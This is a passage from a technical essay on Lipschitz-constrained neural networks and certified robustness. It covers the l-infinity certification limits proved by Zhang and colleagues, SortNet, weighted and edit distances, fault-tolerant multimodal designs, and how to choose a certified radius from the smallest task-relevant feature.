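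These remedies help in some cases but not others. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that bi-Lipschitz constraints reduced feature collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. The constraints could improve the detection of unfamiliar inputs on simple tasks but made no significant difference on more complex ones. Another remedy, training the network to reconstruct its input, did not prevent collapse. In a test in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025), SNGP's uncertainty shrank to zero as the dataset grew, but DUE's did not. Both methods use spectral normalisation, so the constraint alone doesn't determine the result.

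Kinoshita and Toyoizumi put their network into an existing uncertainty method, trained it on Fashion-MNIST, and measured how often an unfamiliar image got a higher uncertainty than a familiar one. Guessing would score 0.5. Their network raised the score from 0.862 to 0.896 when the unfamiliar images were handwritten digits, and from 0.900 to 0.964 when they were letters in unusual typefaces. But they set α to 0 in these runs, so the design guaranteed no minimum response, and the gains aren't evidence that such a guarantee helps. In a smaller test on two crescents of points, with α = 2 and β = 4, their network did keep the region of high confidence closer to the training data than the original method did.

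Even with a perfect lower bound, a small object causes only a small change in the features. If an extractor preserves Euclidean distance exactly, adding an unfamiliar 3-by-3 object that changes the image by 0.52 moves its features by only 0.52. Two ordinary photographs of the same class may be many times further apart, so the method would be unlikely to report more uncertainty when the object is present. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* similarly notes that these constraints assume a fixed distance, which is hard to choose for data such as images.

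### Networks built for ℓ∞

Under ℓ∞, a bright dot has the same norm as an equally strong change to the whole image. This should suit small, high-contrast features, but the usual layers can't exploit this property. In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) prove a sharp limit for networks that combine weighted sums with activations applied to one unit at a time. To keep such a network 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, designers require the absolute values of the weights into each unit to add up to at most 1.

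The theorem concerns Boolean datasets, in which the label and each of the d inputs are either 0 or 1. Any two different points are then exactly 1 apart in ℓ∞, and a nearest-neighbour classifier can certify a radius of 1/2 around each of them. Zhang and colleagues consider labels that depend only on how many inputs are 1, such as whether any, all or most of them are. They prove that for every non-constant rule of this kind, there is a dataset on which no standard network can certify a radius above 1/(2d). With 784 inputs, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit, that limit is about 0.0006, compared with 0.5 for the nearest-neighbour classifier.

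The rule "is any pixel lit?", the simplest test for a small feature, shows where the limit comes from. An image with d pixels can be black except for one lit pixel in d different ways. The weights into a first-layer unit add up to at most 1, so its responses to the d lit pixels also add up to at most 1. The activation can't increase any of these responses, and the weights in each later layer can't raise their total above 1. Each class score's responses to the d pixels therefore also add up to at most 1, an average of at most 1/d per pixel.

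The changes that individual pixels make to the difference between two scores therefore add up to at most 2, so at least one pixel changes it by no more than 2/d. If the network classifies both the black image and the copy that differs in that pixel correctly, the two margins add up to at most 2/d. An ℓ∞ certificate is half the margin, so the two certified radii add up to at most 1/d, and the smaller is at most 1/(2d).

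Taking the maximum of the inputs avoids the limit. This function is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, and its output rises from 0 to 1 when any one pixel in a black image is fully lit. Standard Lipschitz networks can't approximate it well. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for d inputs between 0 and 1, these networks have a largest error of at least 1/2 − 1/(2d). That is at most 1/(2d) better than always outputting 1/2, which has a largest error of 1/2.

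A single unit in the ℓ∞-distance nets described earlier can compute the maximum of its inputs. It outputs ‖x − w‖∞ + b, which equals the largest input when b and every entry of w equal −c, for a large enough c. Two layers of these units can represent any Boolean function. MaxMin networks, which sort values in pairs, can't approximate the maximum of 784 inputs with ten layers or fewer, however wide the layers are, and earlier work used at most four layers.

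The theorem doesn't hold in ℓ2, where a layer can rotate two values a and b into (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 without stretching anything. Taking the absolute value of the second and rotating back gives the larger and smaller of a and b. In ℓ∞, the same rotation has a norm of √2, so the network has to scale it down.

Zhang and colleagues also built SortNet, whose units shift their inputs, take absolute values, sort them and add them with weights that shrink by a factor ρ at each rank. Sorting is slow, so during training each unit instead drops each value with probability ρ and outputs the largest one left, which on average equals the weighted sum. In 2022, SortNet certified 56.9 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 and 40.4 per cent at 8/255. One pass through the training images took about 14 seconds.

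SortNet's certified accuracy on MNIST was 93.4 per cent at a radius of 0.3. Tramèr and colleagues edited images by hand, and some of their edits within that radius changed the digit people saw, so some of these certificates probably cover images with a different correct label. ℓ∞-distance units can also miss faint features, because only the input furthest from its stored value affects the output. Changing another input has no effect until that input becomes the furthest from its own stored value. SortNet reduces this problem by also using the smaller differences, but it gives them less weight the lower they rank.

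### Weighted and perceptual distances

A weighted distance can separate relevant from irrelevant changes that have the same Euclidean length. In the opening example, erasing the nodule and adding one-step noise both had a length of 256 brightness steps. Suppose a network first averages the X-ray over blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, which leaves 1,024 values. If the nodule fills one block, erasing it changes only that block's average, by 32 steps, so the change has a length of 32. The noise mostly cancels within each block, leaving about 1/8 of a step per block and a total length of about 4. Even if the nodule is split evenly among four blocks, erasing it produces a change of length 16, still about four times that of the noise.

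A 1-Lipschitz network applied to these averages can have a certified radius that includes the noise and excludes the nodule, which was impossible with the original distance. But averaging gives more weight to broad changes, so brightening the whole X-ray by one step has a length of 32, the same as the well-placed nodule. Subtracting each image's mean brightness first would remove this shift and hardly affect the nodule, but a gradual change in brightness across the image could still cause the same problem. Averaging also removes all detail within a block. A thin bright line beside an equally dark one in the same block has a length of zero, so the network can't detect it at any contrast. Giving fine detail a small weight instead of none would preserve some of it but weaken the guarantee against fine noise.

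These weights came from knowing the size of the nodule, but they can also be learned during training. In the digit-reconstruction test described earlier, Kuang and colleagues held each network's Lipschitz constant to 1 in a norm that the network had learned. Such a bound has to be converted before it can be compared with a Euclidean one. If a norm weights some directions four times as heavily as others, and measures both input and output, a constant of 1 in that norm can correspond to a Euclidean constant as large as 4. A learned norm can also give little weight to a feature that is rare in the training data.

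Perceptual distances compare two images by the features a trained network gives them, in the hope that these features track what people notice. A 1-Lipschitz classifier on these features has certificates in the perceptual distance, but a guarantee about pixels also requires a Lipschitz bound on the feature network. Feature collapse is also a danger. If the feature network gives nearly the same features to X-rays with and without a nodule, the perceptual distance between them is close to zero, and almost any certificate covers the nodule's removal.

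### Edit distance for text

Brau and colleagues explain that the margin formula works for any distance in which each layer has a known Lipschitz constant, so the input doesn't have to be an image. For text, they describe a method by Abad Rocamora and others that uses the Levenshtein distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. The method certifies in a single run of the network that a given number of edits won't change the prediction.

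Counting edits suits spelling mistakes, but one edit can also reverse a sentence's meaning. "The drug is now recommended" and "The drug is not recommended" differ by one letter, so a classifier certified against even one character edit on either sentence must give both the same label. Edit distance is a whole number, so the certified radius can't be smaller than one edit without being zero. A distance that gave more weight to edits that turn one valid word into another would allow protection against most misspellings without covering this pair, but someone would have to choose the weights and derive new bounds for the layers.

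### Separate sensitive and stable parts

When a task needs both sensitivity and stability, designers can assign them to different parts of the network. *Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning* (Altinses and Schwung, 2026) describes such a design for simulated industrial robots that combine a camera with motion sensors. An encoder turns the readings into features, and a detector checks the features for faults. If it finds one, a corrector repairs the features before a decoder reconstructs the readings. Otherwise, the features skip the corrector.

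The detector needs features that respond to faults. If a fault changes the input by length n, and the features must move by at least m for the fault to be detected, the encoder's Lipschitz constant must be at least m/n. For m = 0.5, the target Altinses and Schwung use, a change of length 0.52 requires a constant of only 0.96, but a change of 0.05 requires 10. They train the encoder on clean data alone, because training it to resist corruption would erase the signal the detector needs. They then train the corrector for the opposite purpose, using penalties that make the features of faulty and clean readings similar.

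They also argue that a local fault stays easier to see after a convolution than after a dense layer, which spreads it across every output. This is plausible if both layers pass on the same total change, since a convolution concentrates it in fewer places. However, their theorem instead assumes weights of equal variance. Under that assumption, their formulas show that each affected output changes at least as much in the dense layer, so the theorem doesn't establish an advantage for convolutions.

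In tests, the detector caught 84 per cent of sensor faults and 86 per cent of camera faults, and over 99 per cent of its fault reports were right. The system's combined reconstruction error was 37, 15 and 10 per cent below that of the best rival on three datasets. On the hardest dataset, which involved two robots, its camera error was nearly four times that of one rival, but its lower sensor error offset this. The rivals have different architectures, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of giving each part its own sensitivity.

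Altinses and Schwung estimate a Lipschitz constant above 2 for the detector and about 0.01 for the corrector. If 0.01 were the corrector's constant from input to output, features a distance of 1 apart would come out at most 0.01 apart, and the decoder could hardly reconstruct different robot positions from them. The figure therefore probably describes something narrower. Neither number is a guaranteed bound. The method controls sensitivity through penalties and by clipping the gradients that update the weights. Clipping limits the size of a training step but does not cap the finished network's response.

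Switching between the two routes also creates a problem for any guarantee on the whole system. Suppose the corrected and uncorrected outputs differ by 0.5 for an input at the detector's threshold. An arbitrarily small change to that input can change the route and move the output by 0.5, so the whole system has no finite Lipschitz constant, however stable the corrector is.

If each part had a proven bound, the system would still have some guarantee. If the detector's score is 0.3 from its threshold and its Lipschitz constant is 2, no input change smaller than 0.15 can flip the switch. Within that distance, the bound for the chosen route applies. The system's certified radius is then the smaller of the switch's radius and the route's radius, so a very sensitive detector can make it very small.

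Blending the two routes' outputs instead of switching between them removes the jump. If the detector's score sets the proportions, the blend's Lipschitz constant is at most the larger of the two routes' constants, plus the detector's constant times the largest difference between the two outputs. For example, if both routes have constant 1, the detector has constant 2, and the outputs differ by at most 0.5, the blend's constant is at most 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.

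A medical system could use a certified classifier for the overall diagnosis and an unconstrained detector to alert a radiologist to small lesions. The diagnosis would keep its certificate as long as the alerts couldn't change the diagnosis. The alerts would have no certificate, so an attacker might suppress real ones or trigger false ones.

### Choosing the radius from the smallest relevant feature

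Whichever remedy developers choose, they should base the certified radius on the task, not on customary benchmark values. Experts can list the smallest and faintest features that ought to change the answer. They then edit real inputs to add or remove each feature, altering as little as possible, and confirm that other experts would give the edited input a different answer. The length of the edit estimates the label-changing distance. Developers should measure it after all resizing and rescaling, with the same distance metric the certificate uses.

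This estimate can only be too high, because a shorter edit might also change the answer. So it helps to fade each edit until the experts begin to disagree, and to base the radius on the shortest edit that still convinces them.

The radius should be below half that length, so that both the original and the edited input can have that radius. For the X-ray, this gives a Euclidean radius below 0.5, which is too small to cover the one-step noise. With the block averages, the nodule's shortest length is 16 steps, so the radius must be below 8, which can still cover noise of length 4. If no allowed radius covers the noise, the developer needs a different distance measure, a better sensor or a weaker guarantee.

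A suitable radius allows the network to respond correctly but doesn't guarantee that it will. Developers can test the trained network by comparing its response to a relevant change with its responses to irrelevant changes of the same length. For the nodule, the irrelevant changes could include the one-step noise, a spot of the same size and brightness outside the body, and the nodule's 64 pixel changes scattered at random over the image. Scattering the changes keeps their ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ0 sizes the same, so any difference in response must come from the arrangement of the pixels or their position in the image.

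Sensitivity should be measured on the score for "nodule" minus the score for "clear", since a large change in the features may never affect the decision. With L = 1, a change of length 1.0 can move this difference by at most 1.41. If erasing the nodule lowers the difference by 1.2 while irrelevant changes move it by about 0.1, the network is using most of the sensitivity the bound allows on the right feature. If the answer still doesn't change, the starting margin was too large. If all the changes move the difference by about 0.1, the network has lost the feature somewhere between the input and the scores. If they all move it by about 1.2, the network responds to irrelevant changes as strongly as to the nodule, and a looser bound would strengthen both responses.
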